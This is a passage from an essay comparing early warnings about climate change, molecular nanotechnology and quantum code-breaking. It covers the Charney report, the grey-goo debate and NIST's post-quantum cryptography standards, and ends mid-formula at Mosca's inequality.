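The world actually warmed by about 1.2°C. The calculation leaves out the warming from methane and other greenhouse gases, and the cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that mostly reflect sunlight. Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, estimates that these have largely cancelled each other out since 1970, but estimates for aerosols are very uncertain. The calculation also ignores the warming still to come in 1967 from earlier emissions, which makes it too low, and assumes that the oceans warm up at once, which makes it too high. With today's central estimate of 3°C for the sensitivity, it gives 1.2°C, the same as the observed warming, but the match is partly luck because the oceans have not caught up yet.

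### The Charney report of 1979

By the late 1970s, Manabe's group and a NASA group under James Hansen had three-dimensional models of the whole atmosphere. The White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess how reliable the models were. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met for five days in July 1979 at Woods Hole, Massachusetts.

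*Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, examined what would happen to the climate if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. It did not forecast emissions, because these depended on economics and politics, which the group did not feel competent to predict. The group began with the extra heat that a doubling would trap, about 4 watts per square metre, which they trusted to within 25 per cent. For this much heating, the more realistic models gave 2 to 3.5°C of warming. The group then looked for any overlooked process that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and found none strong enough. They settled on 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, a wider range than the models had given, because all the models might share the same faults.

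This estimate has held up very well. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, so four decades of research halved the width of the range and hardly moved its centre. The World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019) notes that when the group made the forecast, the world had if anything been cooling since the middle of the century, so a forecast that simply extended the recent trend would have got the direction wrong.

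The group's most important point for governments was that warming could lag decades behind the rise in carbon dioxide, because the deep ocean could absorb so much heat. By the time people noticed the warming, much more would be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

### How the forecasts turned out

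*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with observed temperatures up to 2017. The main count excludes the 2007 projection because ten years was too short a test. Of the remaining 17, ten agreed with the observed warming to within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

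A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people burn more or less fuel than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, the extra heat trapped in each square metre:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing. Suppose a model projects 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, but the forcing rises by only 1 watt and the world warms by 0.6°C. The forecast was 50% too high, but the physics was right, because the warming per watt was 0.6°C in both the model and the world. That gives an implied response of 2.2°C to doubled carbon dioxide in both cases. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

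| Projection | Compared directly | After allowing for actual forcing |
|---|---|---|
| J. Murray Mitchell, 1970 | Agrees | Too high |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too low | Too low |
| Sawyer, 1972 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | Too high | Agrees |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | Too high | Agrees |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, low scenario | Too low | Too high |

The clearest failure was the 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, whose model had an unusually low sensitivity and missed on both counts. The best-known projection, the middle scenario that Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing grew 27 per cent too fast, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more of the industrial gases that the ozone treaty soon restricted. Correcting for that (1.54 divided by 1.27)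 leaves an overestimate of about a fifth, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

The correction is fair as a test of the physics, since emissions depend on decisions that no climate model could predict. But it sets aside the modellers' errors about emissions, so ten out of 17 is the relevant score for someone who only wanted to know how warm the world would be in 2017.

The count of 17 also makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Three of the projections are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model, and others come from related models. Several from the 1970s did well because their errors cancelled. They left out the delay in warming caused by the oceans, but also every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The skill score is a better measure. It is one for a perfect forecast and zero for a forecast no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 both before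 and after the correction, so the models were clearly useful, but the correction mainly improved a few projections that had assumed badly wrong emissions.

### What Exxon's scientists expected

The oil company Exxon ran its own climate research from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, and found 16 temperature projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. By Hausfather's tests, ten matched the observed warming directly, and 12 matched it after the correction for forcing. On average, Exxon's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as scientists in universities and government. They also dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that man-made warming would first be detectable in about 2000, give or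 take five years. The IPCC announced a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995.

The company said something different in public. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood climate change well enough to make "reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes.

Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits over climate damage, including some against the company, but they used published methods that others can repeat. The similarity to academic forecasts is less surprising given that four of the 16 projections came from outside scientists and Exxon's staff produced 11 of the other 12 with academic co-authors. Five of the 12 documents that contain projections are papers in the scientific literature, so the company did not keep all of this work secret. The study still establishes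 that the company's leaders had access to a good forecast, so a lack of scientific information can't explain their public doubts.

### Why accurate forecasts did not bring early action

After the Charney report, Congress ordered a fuller study, which appeared in 1983 and recommended more research rather than any change in fuel use. Governments first agreed to act together in 1992, when they signed the United Nations climate convention. It commits them to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but sets no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country has to submit a plan, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The world released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025,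 roughly 70 per cent more than in 1992.

The response time depends on what counts as the first sound statement of the hazard. Arrhenius described the mechanism in 1896 but saw no harm in it, so Revelle's 1965 appendix is a better starting point. The first national carbon tax, in Finland, came 25 years after the appendix, and the Kyoto Protocol came 32 years after it but did not enter into force until 2005. The warning lead time was about ten years if the harm is dated to the 1970s, when human influence first exceeded natural variability, or thirty if it is dated to when scientists announced that they had detected that influence. On either date, the harm began before there was a binding treaty.

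More accurate forecasts would probably not have helped much. Archer and Pierrehumbert note that even Arrhenius's alarming figure of 6°C caused little concern for decades, and they doubt that a different number would have changed history. The delay that Charney's group described was a bigger obstacle, because in 1979 politicians had to trust modellers about a warming that nobody could see. The estimate also ran from 1.5 to 4.5°C, so people who wanted to wait could point to the low end. The high end was just as possible, and was a reason to act quickly.

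The world also already faced the control side of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is hard to change once it is entrenched. Fossil fuels powered most industry and transport, and replacing them meant replacing power stations, vehicles and furnaces that would otherwise have lasted for decades. A country that cut its emissions paid the full cost itself, while the benefit went to everyone, mostly people not yet born. Some of the firms that stood to lose had money to spend on encouraging doubt. It is hard to say how much this delayed action, since the other obstacles would have remained even if Exxon had repeated in public everything its scientists had told it.

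The early work did bring some benefits. Governments signed the 1992 convention three years before the IPCC announced it had detected human influence, so they acted, however weakly, on a forecast. If nobody had built a model until the warming was obvious, governments would presumably have spent those years arguing about the cause. The stratospheric cooling predicted in 1967 helped settle that argument by ruling out the Sun as the main cause. Keeling's record may be the most valuable product, because nobody could have gone back later to take the monthly readings he began in 1958. Air trapped in ice shows only roughly how much carbon dioxide there was in the past.

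Charney's group also had advantages that people who study future inventions lack. A century earlier, physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and people were already burning fossil fuels. The group had to forecast the effects of more of a familiar gas rather than the design of a machine that did not exist. They could then check the forecast against each new year's temperatures. Even so, climate forecasters often went wrong where the answer depended on people's choices. Most of the early modellers overestimated how fast carbon dioxide would rise, while Arrhenius and Callendar had badly underestimated it.

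## Preparing for a technology that did not arrive: molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had much less evidence than the climate modellers when he began to warn about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Nobody had made one, and that is still true about forty years later.

### Drexler's proposal

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, started from the living cell. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads a strand of RNA and joins small molecules in the order it specifies. Cells also contain motors, pumps and cables, each a few molecules across. Drexler argued that engineers could build machines from parts like these, and he described a path with three steps:

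1. Learn to design new proteins that fold into a chosen shape.
2. Build machines from them that hold reactive molecules in exact positions, so that they react only where the designer wants.
3. Use those machines to build a second generation from tougher materials, which could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

The first step looked hopeless to many chemists because they could not predict how natural proteins fold. Drexler replied that an engineer only needs some proteins that fold predictably. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 amino acids. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, the engineer would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. By 1988 he could point to alpha-4, a protein chemists had designed from scratch that was more than twice as stable as natural proteins of its size.

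The 1981 paper mentions "opportunities and dangers" in one sentence. Drexler described both at length in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint his account of an "assembler", a box smaller than a cell with a robot arm that adds molecules to a structure as a coded tape directs. With a few additions, it could also copy itself. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for such a replicator and assumed that it could place a million atoms a second, so a copy would take 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is enough for 36 rounds of copying:

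2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion replicators

The replicators would double in number every 17 minutes, and in less than a day they would together weigh a tonne.

Drexler feared that a replicator able to feed on living things might escape and turn the whole biosphere into copies of itself. People in the field came to call this outcome "grey goo". The physicist Freeman Dyson had spoken about self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle count among the earliest warnings.

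### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for technologies such as molecular nanotechnology. In February 1999, the institute gathered about a dozen people in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar, to draft rules for developers. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version in June 2000. The drafters took the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA as evidence that advance preparation can work.

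The main technical rules in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* are about stopping an escaped machine from multiplying:

| Rule | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Build no replicator that can copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment | An escaped machine has no offspring |
| Make machines depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature | An escaped machine starves |
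| Broadcast the instructions for copying from outside | Copying stops when the signal stops |
| Encrypt any blueprint that a machine carries | Machines cannot evolve |
| Program an expiry date and keep records of all copying | Old machines shut down, and investigators can trace the rest |

The encryption rule is meant to keep the machines from evolving. A small copying error in an ordinary blueprint might produce a slightly different machine that still works, and natural selection could then favour the machines that spread best. If the blueprint is suitably encrypted, a single wrong symbol makes the whole text decode to nonsense. Nearly every mutant would fail to work, so selection would have almost nothing to act on.

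The "vitamin" rule resembles biologists' proposal at Asilomar to use weakened *E. coli*. Biologists tested the strains and found them hardier than expected. But no machine existed on which to test the Foresight rules, so nobody could learn which ones would fail.

The drafters declined to support a treaty because, they argued, a ban with 99.99 per cent compliance would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. This is a serious objection to a ban, but it also applies to voluntary guidelines, which anyone willing to break a treaty would ignore. To address this, the drafters proposed denying those people access to advanced technology and markets, and offering cheaper insurance to developers who complied. These measures might influence a company but would probably not deter an army.

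### Freitas's calculation

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* urging scientists to give up research that might lead to dangerous self-replicating machines. The debate had produced many warnings but few quantitative estimates. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to work out how fast grey goo could spread and whether anyone would notice in time.

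Freitas began with the smallest machine that could plausibly digest living matter. It had about 70 million atoms, weighed 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and copied itself in 100 seconds. All life on Earth weighs roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. About 23 per cent of that is carbon, the main material of his machines, so they could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If every new part starts work as soon as it is finished,

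mass after *t* seconds = starting mass × e^(*t*/100)

and one machine reaches that total in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

This assumes that the machines are always next to fresh food. If they drifted on the wind at ten metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the planet from one starting point. But an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance offers little protection against a deliberate attack.

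Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would give off about 100 million joules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by growing warmer and radiating more of it to space, so

time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat radiated at the new temperature − sunlight absorbed)

He estimated that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat. If the surface were 4°C warmer, the Earth would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbed from the Sun, so shedding that heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Replicators that finished the last doubling in twelve days would heat the surface to 100°C and boil the water in their food.

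The limit would also apply early. If the replicators kept the average surface temperature to 27°C, heat would start to slow them when they made up only 0.001 per cent of living matter. The 17 doublings still to go would take about seven months. Freitas concluded that infrared satellites could spot the hot areas in time for people to respond.

The 20-month estimate looks too long, however. By Freitas's own estimate, burning every living thing on Earth would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assigned to the last doubling. With that lower figure, the last doubling could take about four months and cause the same 4°C of warming. The argument also assumes that the machines are wasteful. Drexler thought that some future process might give off a thousandth as much heat, in which case the last doubling could take under twenty minutes without boiling anything. Freitas considered this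 unlikely because nobody had a design for it and because plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

Freitas also considered airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. If they were detected only once they had dimmed the Sun by one per cent, they would block it out three and a half hours later. He proposed that tiny non-replicating robots catch them by carrying a net of carbon fibres through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The sky would already have gone dark, but the robots could catch up because the replicators would have run short of sunlight and stopped multiplying exponentially. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning.

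Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to the debate but raised several concerns. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply on the same mailing list, raised what may be the most important objection, that the first military products of such a technology would be better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons, so people would have to survive those before anyone fought with microscopic robots. Joy had already objected in his essay that a defensive swarm might attack the biosphere.

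Freitas recommended infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface, a long research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building self-replicating machines that forage for themselves. No government seems to have adopted any of these for the reason he gave.

### Factories without free-living replicators

In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. They described a desktop factory with fixed arms and conveyors, supplied with prepared chemicals by people and controlled by a computer. One factory can make the parts for a second, so production can still double repeatedly, but no component can move about, gather raw materials or copy itself. The Foresight Institute revised its guidelines the same year and compared a machine removed from such a system to "a light bulb pulled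 from its socket".

A runaway replicator, or "grey goo", would need to move, process many kinds of raw material and carry its own blueprint. A manufacturer has no reason to build in these abilities, so grey goo would almost certainly have to be a deliberate weapon. Phoenix and Drexler thought grey goo was less urgent than an arms race in ordinary weapons, which molecular factories could make in enormous numbers.

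Drexler had described factories of this kind in his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Much of the work at the Foresight workshop and in Freitas's calculation, seven and eight years later, therefore dealt with a machine that was no longer needed for manufacturing. That work was still partly justified, because a weapons designer might want such a machine. But people who feared a laboratory accident could have learned much earlier that the safer design was also simpler.

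### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley of Rice University shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had drawn him into nanotechnology, but in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers, machines that would place atoms one at a time, were impossible. He reasoned that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around the reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

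The two men then debated the question in four letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and each molecule's atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours.

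Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they work in water. Water-based machines cannot make silicon crystals, steel or anything else that water would spoil. If Drexler wanted machines that worked in a vacuum, he needed a kind of chemistry that nobody had demonstrated. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction but seldom the desired one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at the same time. An enzyme manages this by surrounding the molecules with a large and carefully shaped group of other atoms. Smalley expected the reactions that a simple arm could perform reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

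Drexler's best argument was that a machine could do much of what an enzyme does by controlling where molecules meet. In a liquid, molecules collide at random and may react at any of several places. A mechanical arm can keep a molecule away from everything except its target, which prevents most unwanted reactions, and can hold it against the target while thermal vibration gives it more than a trillion chances to react each second. If a reaction still goes wrong, the designer can pick another, since an engineer doesn't need every reaction to work, just as he doesn't need every protein to fold predictably.

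Smalley's argument about fingers fails because it applies to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His argument about the short list is much better. A short list might be enough if it included the steps for building diamond, but Drexler supported his choice of reactions with calculations rather than experiments. In the same year, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and push others back in. They showed that mechanical force can make and break chosen bonds, but only for one element on one very cold surface. The physicist Richard Jones also objected that the machines in cells are soft and depend on constant buffeting by water molecules. That makes them poor evidence for miniature factories with rigid gears, though they are good evidence that some kind of nanotechnology is possible.

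Both men also considered the public's reaction. Smalley had just read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of the children assumed self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. He accused Drexler's circle of having "scared our children". Drexler thought false reassurance would bring a worse backlash later, and he asked for an independent scientific review.

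### Where the public money went

The magazine published the letters on 1 December 2003. Two days later the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law, authorising about $3.7 billion over four years. Most of the money supported new materials, electronics and medicine, although according to The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, many lawmakers thought they were investing in Drexler's kind of manufacturing. The act also ordered a one-time study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves in a liquid, whereas Drexler's proposal depended on machines to position them.

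The National Research Council considered Drexler's idea of molecular factories in its review, *A Matter of Size* (2006). It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might become, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory. This was a sensible answer to the dispute, but it came twenty years after *Engines of Creation* and did not lead to a large programme.

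Public safety money went to a hazard that already existed. Companies were selling or developing products with nanoparticles, grains less than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, and nobody knew much about what they did in the body. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for immediate research on their effects and for rules to limit exposure. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, describes nanoparticle safety as the one ethical or policy issue on which a broad consensus was forming. Environmentalists feared pollution, consumer groups feared cancer, and businesses feared that the public would reject their products.

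Carbon nanotubes were an obvious candidate for study because long ones are shaped much like asbestos fibres. Asbestos causes a cancer of the lining of the chest, partly because the body's scavenging cells cannot swallow a fibre longer than themselves. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected 50 micrograms of long, short or tangled nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, where a similar lining covers the organs. For comparison, they injected other mice with long or short asbestos fibres or ordinary carbon powder.

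Long nanotubes and long asbestos both caused inflammation within a day, and scar-like lumps called granulomas within a week. The carbon powder and the short and tangled nanotubes had little effect, so the danger came from the length of the fibres rather than from the carbon. Poland's team called this a pilot study. They injected the fibres instead of letting the mice breathe them in, and a week was too short to see whether cancer developed. Still, manufacturers learned that shorter or more tangled tubes would probably be safer. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a limit of one microgram of nanotubes and nanofibres per cubic metre of air.

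Anthony Seaton, an expert on lung disease, worked on both the British report and the mouse study, and later contributed to the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection of reflections on the report. His work on both the report and the study suggests how quickly this research could move from a recommendation to an experiment. Researchers could buy the material and compare it with reference samples of asbestos, a fibre already known to be deadly.

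Some American funding also went to research on how society should prepare for new technologies. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, led a federally funded centre that developed "anticipatory governance", which means building the ability to manage a technology while it is still easy to change, without relying on a forecast of what it will do. The centre's staff worked out several plausible futures for a technology, discussed them with members of the public, and placed social scientists in laboratories to talk with researchers about their choices. The approach responds directly to Collingridge's dilemma and, unlike the work of the Foresight drafters, does not depend on a single design. Its success is hard to measure, because if a laboratory changes its plans after such a conversation, nobody can easily tell whether the change prevented any harm.

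### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Chemists have learned to make molecular motors and a "nanocar". Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, points out that they still build these piecemeal by ordinary chemistry. Drexler said in 2022 that people were still making the tools to make the tools the field would need.

AI has brought the most progress on the first of his three steps. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington developed RFdiffusion, an AI model that starts from a random arrangement of protein parts and gradually corrects it into a shape that a protein should be able to fold into. A later version also models the other molecules that a protein touches. The Foresight Institute's *De novo protein design space extends far beyond biology* connects protein design with the path Drexler proposed in 1981. He was right that chemists could design proteins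 before they could predict how natural ones fold, but the two problems turned out to be closely related. RFdiffusion's developers built it from a network they had trained to predict protein structures.

The Institute has also designed proteins that make limestone-like minerals grow. This is a modest start on using proteins to build harder materials, though the proteins only encourage a crystal to form and do not place its atoms one by one. AI may shorten the remaining steps, but it has far less data to learn from for them than it had for proteins. Biologists had worked out the structures of well over 100,000 natural proteins by the time these models appeared, whereas physicists have performed very few kinds of reaction by mechanically positioning atoms or molecules.

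### What forty years of warning bought

The warning lead time, counted from *Engines of Creation*, is already forty years, and it will keep growing until somebody builds an assembler or shows that it can't be built. The warning may prove false or merely early. People used little of this time. Most of the technical safety work appeared between 1999 and 2004, much of it by a small group who knew one another. After that, they had no prototype to examine and no new measurements to debate. According to its *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the Foresight Institute helped write international standards for ordinary nanotechnology from 2005.

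Some of the results would still be useful. The most valuable is the desktop factory, because it removes the danger of an accident instead of trying to contain it, and a developer could adopt it from the start. Freitas's method depends only on energy and heat, so it would apply to anything that turns living matter into copies of itself, though someone would need to redo the numbers. The "vitamin" rule has worked in biology. In 2015 two American teams altered *E. coli* so that it could not live without an amino acid not found in nature, and one of them found no escapes among about a hundred billion cells. But the teams were following the tradition of Asilomar and would probably have done the same without the Foresight guidelines.

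No one has found a use for the expiry dates, encrypted blueprints and atmospheric nets. They were meant for free-living machines, and would matter only if someone built such machines on purpose and chose to follow the rules, or if defenders had equally advanced technology. None of the safety work deals in any depth with the arms race that Phoenix and Drexler came to consider the greater danger.

The work cost very little, but the alarm had wider effects. Joy's essay introduced many campaigning groups to these fears, and one of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research (Hughes, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, 2007). The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama also wanted a moratorium (National Academies, *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering*, 2004). Governments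 kept increasing their spending, so the alarm probably did little direct harm to research. The publicity may also have done some good by drawing attention to nanoparticles. The British government commissioned the Royal Society's report in June 2003, soon after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

A more lasting harm was that grey goo became the best-known idea about molecular manufacturing. Scientists who wanted funding for ordinary nanotechnology had a strong reason to call molecular manufacturing impossible, and Drexler complained that this belief had held back American progress. If he was right, the belief may also have postponed the dangers, but it discouraged experiments that could have shown whether there was anything to prepare for. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, later reviewed the subject. It knew of arguments that atomically precise manufacturing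 could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about other kinds of nanotechnology. Public safety research had concentrated on those other kinds, which researchers could test on mice and get results within a week.

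## Building the defence before the attack exists: cryptography against quantum computers

Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break the internet's codes, just as nobody has built Drexler's assembler. But cryptographers have been able to test defences meant to withstand one for years, because they can attack a new code with mathematics and ordinary computers.

### What Shor's algorithm would break

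Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps a private key that unscrambles it. The system is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but no known method lets ordinary computers split a well-chosen product of 617 digits (2,048 bits) back into its primes in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common kind, relies on a different calculation that is also easy to do but very hard to reverse. Both also provide digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a software update.

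In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can multiply repeatedly by 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 7 to half that number, the second power, gives 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

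With a 617-digit number, the pattern may take so long to repeat that no ordinary computer could step through it. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. Shor found a way to make these values interfere so that most wrong answers cancel out. A measurement then gives a strong clue to the length of the pattern.

Like Szilard's patent, Shor's result was a conditional warning about a machine that did not exist. It was a much better warning because Shor had a proof and identified exactly which codes would fail. Many physicists doubted that anyone could build the machine. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond argued that noise would ruin any large quantum calculation, although Shor had already published a way to correct such errors. The US Government Accountability Office's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that some experts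 expected a code-breaking machine within 10 to 20 years. If they are right, the warning will have come 40 to 50 years before the machine.

### Codes that hide a secret in errors

Some replacements for RSA are older than Shor's algorithm. Robert McEliece devised an encryption system based on error-correcting codes in 1978, and in 1979 Ralph Merkle worked out a way to sign messages using only hash functions. Shor's algorithm doesn't work on either, but McEliece's keys were very large and Merkle's signatures were awkward to use, so few people wanted them while RSA seemed safe.

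The design that now matters most comes from Oded Regev, who proposed it in 2005. He hid a secret in equations that are all slightly wrong. A toy version uses remainders after division by 101. The receiver picks the secret number 33, multiplies it by random numbers and adds a small error each time:

| Random number (published) | Remainder of random number × 33 | Error | Result (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
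| 12 | 93 | 1 | 94 |
| 80 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

To send a 1, the sender adds up the published columns, which gives 92 and 110, and subtracts 101 from the 110 to get 9. The sender then adds 50, about half of 101, to the 9 and transmits 92 and 59. The receiver multiplies 92 by 33, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 101, and subtracts that 6 from 59. The result is 53, which is close to 50, so the message was a 1. To send a 0, the sender would not add the 50, and the receiver would get 3, which is close to zero.

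Anyone could find a single secret number by trying all 101 possible values, but the smallest version of the current standard has 512 secret numbers. An eavesdropper could still find them with school algebra if the equations were exact, but the equations contain errors that grow with each step of the algebra until the results are useless. Mathematicians call this a lattice problem because solving it amounts to finding which point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions is nearest to a given point.

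The first PQCrypto conference, on "post-quantum" cryptography, met in Leuven, Belgium, in May 2006, twelve years after Shor's result. 2006 is a reasonable date for the start of organised work on the defence.

### The NIST competition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency whose encryption standards much of the world follows, started a small project on the problem in 2012. In August 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government secrets, announced it would move to quantum-resistant codes. In December 2016 NIST invited the public to submit designs. By the deadline a year later, cryptographers had sent in 82 candidates, and NIST accepted 69 for the first round. Teams came from 26 countries, and everyone was free to attack everyone else's designs.

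Many attacks succeeded. The designers of five candidates had withdrawn them by the summer of 2018. The two most important breaks came in 2022, after years of scrutiny, and neither needed a quantum computer.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, hid its secret in a large set of quadratic equations. NIST had made it one of three finalists for signatures. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed how to recover a Rainbow private key at the lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop.

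SIKE used maps between elliptic curves, and its basic idea dated from 2011. NIST moved it into a fourth round of study on 5 July 2022. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken its lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core, and they later cut the time to about ten minutes. Their attack relied on a theorem that had been public since 1997 but belonged to a branch of pure mathematics that few cryptographers studied.

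These breaks are the best evidence that the competition worked, since attackers found the flaws while hardly anyone depended on the schemes. They also show that several years without a successful attack are weak evidence that a scheme is secure. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* recalls that Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, advised against using SIKE for the next 20 years. The same contributor complains that the competition took too long, and would have preferred NIST to pick the most promising candidates early because adoption is so slow. That would probably have worked for the lattice schemes, which were already among the favourites, but NIST might also have picked Rainbow, which looked promising until its fifth year in the competition.

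In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, tested SIKE on real connections, combined with an established elliptic-curve method. An eavesdropper would have had to break both, so users were not exposed when SIKE was broken three years later. Such "hybrids" let people adopt a new code early without trusting it completely.

Tests on ordinary computers can cover only part of the defence, because a code that withstands them might still fall to a quantum algorithm that nobody has thought of. Mathematicians can look for such algorithms on paper and check each other's work. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer in Beijing, alarmed the field by announcing a quantum attack on lattice problems. Within eight days, two researchers had independently found a fatal error in it.

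In July 2022 NIST chose four schemes, three of which use lattices. In August 2024 it published the first three final standards: ML-KEM for encryption, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices, and SLH-DSA builds on Merkle's idea. NIST's original timetable allowed three to five years for analysis and two more for drafts, and the drafts appeared within that period, in August 2023.

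| Stage | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised research | First PQCrypto conference, 2006 | NIST's call for designs, 2016 | 10 |
| Standard-setting | Call for designs, 2016 | First standards, 2024 | 8 |
| Adoption, by the current US deadline | First standards, 2024 | 2030 | 6 |
| Adoption, by the NSA's general estimate | First standards, 2024 | 2044 or later | 20 or more |

The last row, which refers to military and intelligence systems, comes from an NSA document quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The first binding American requirements came 28 years after Shor's result, when the NSA (2022) told owners and suppliers of these systems which algorithms they would have to use.

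### Mosca's inequality

Encryption has an unusual weakness as a defence, because it can fail after the fact. A spy can record scrambled messages today, store them, and read them once the machine exists. The NSA says this is already happening, in a release quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned the problem into a simple test. The work has started too late if

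*x* + *y* > *z*

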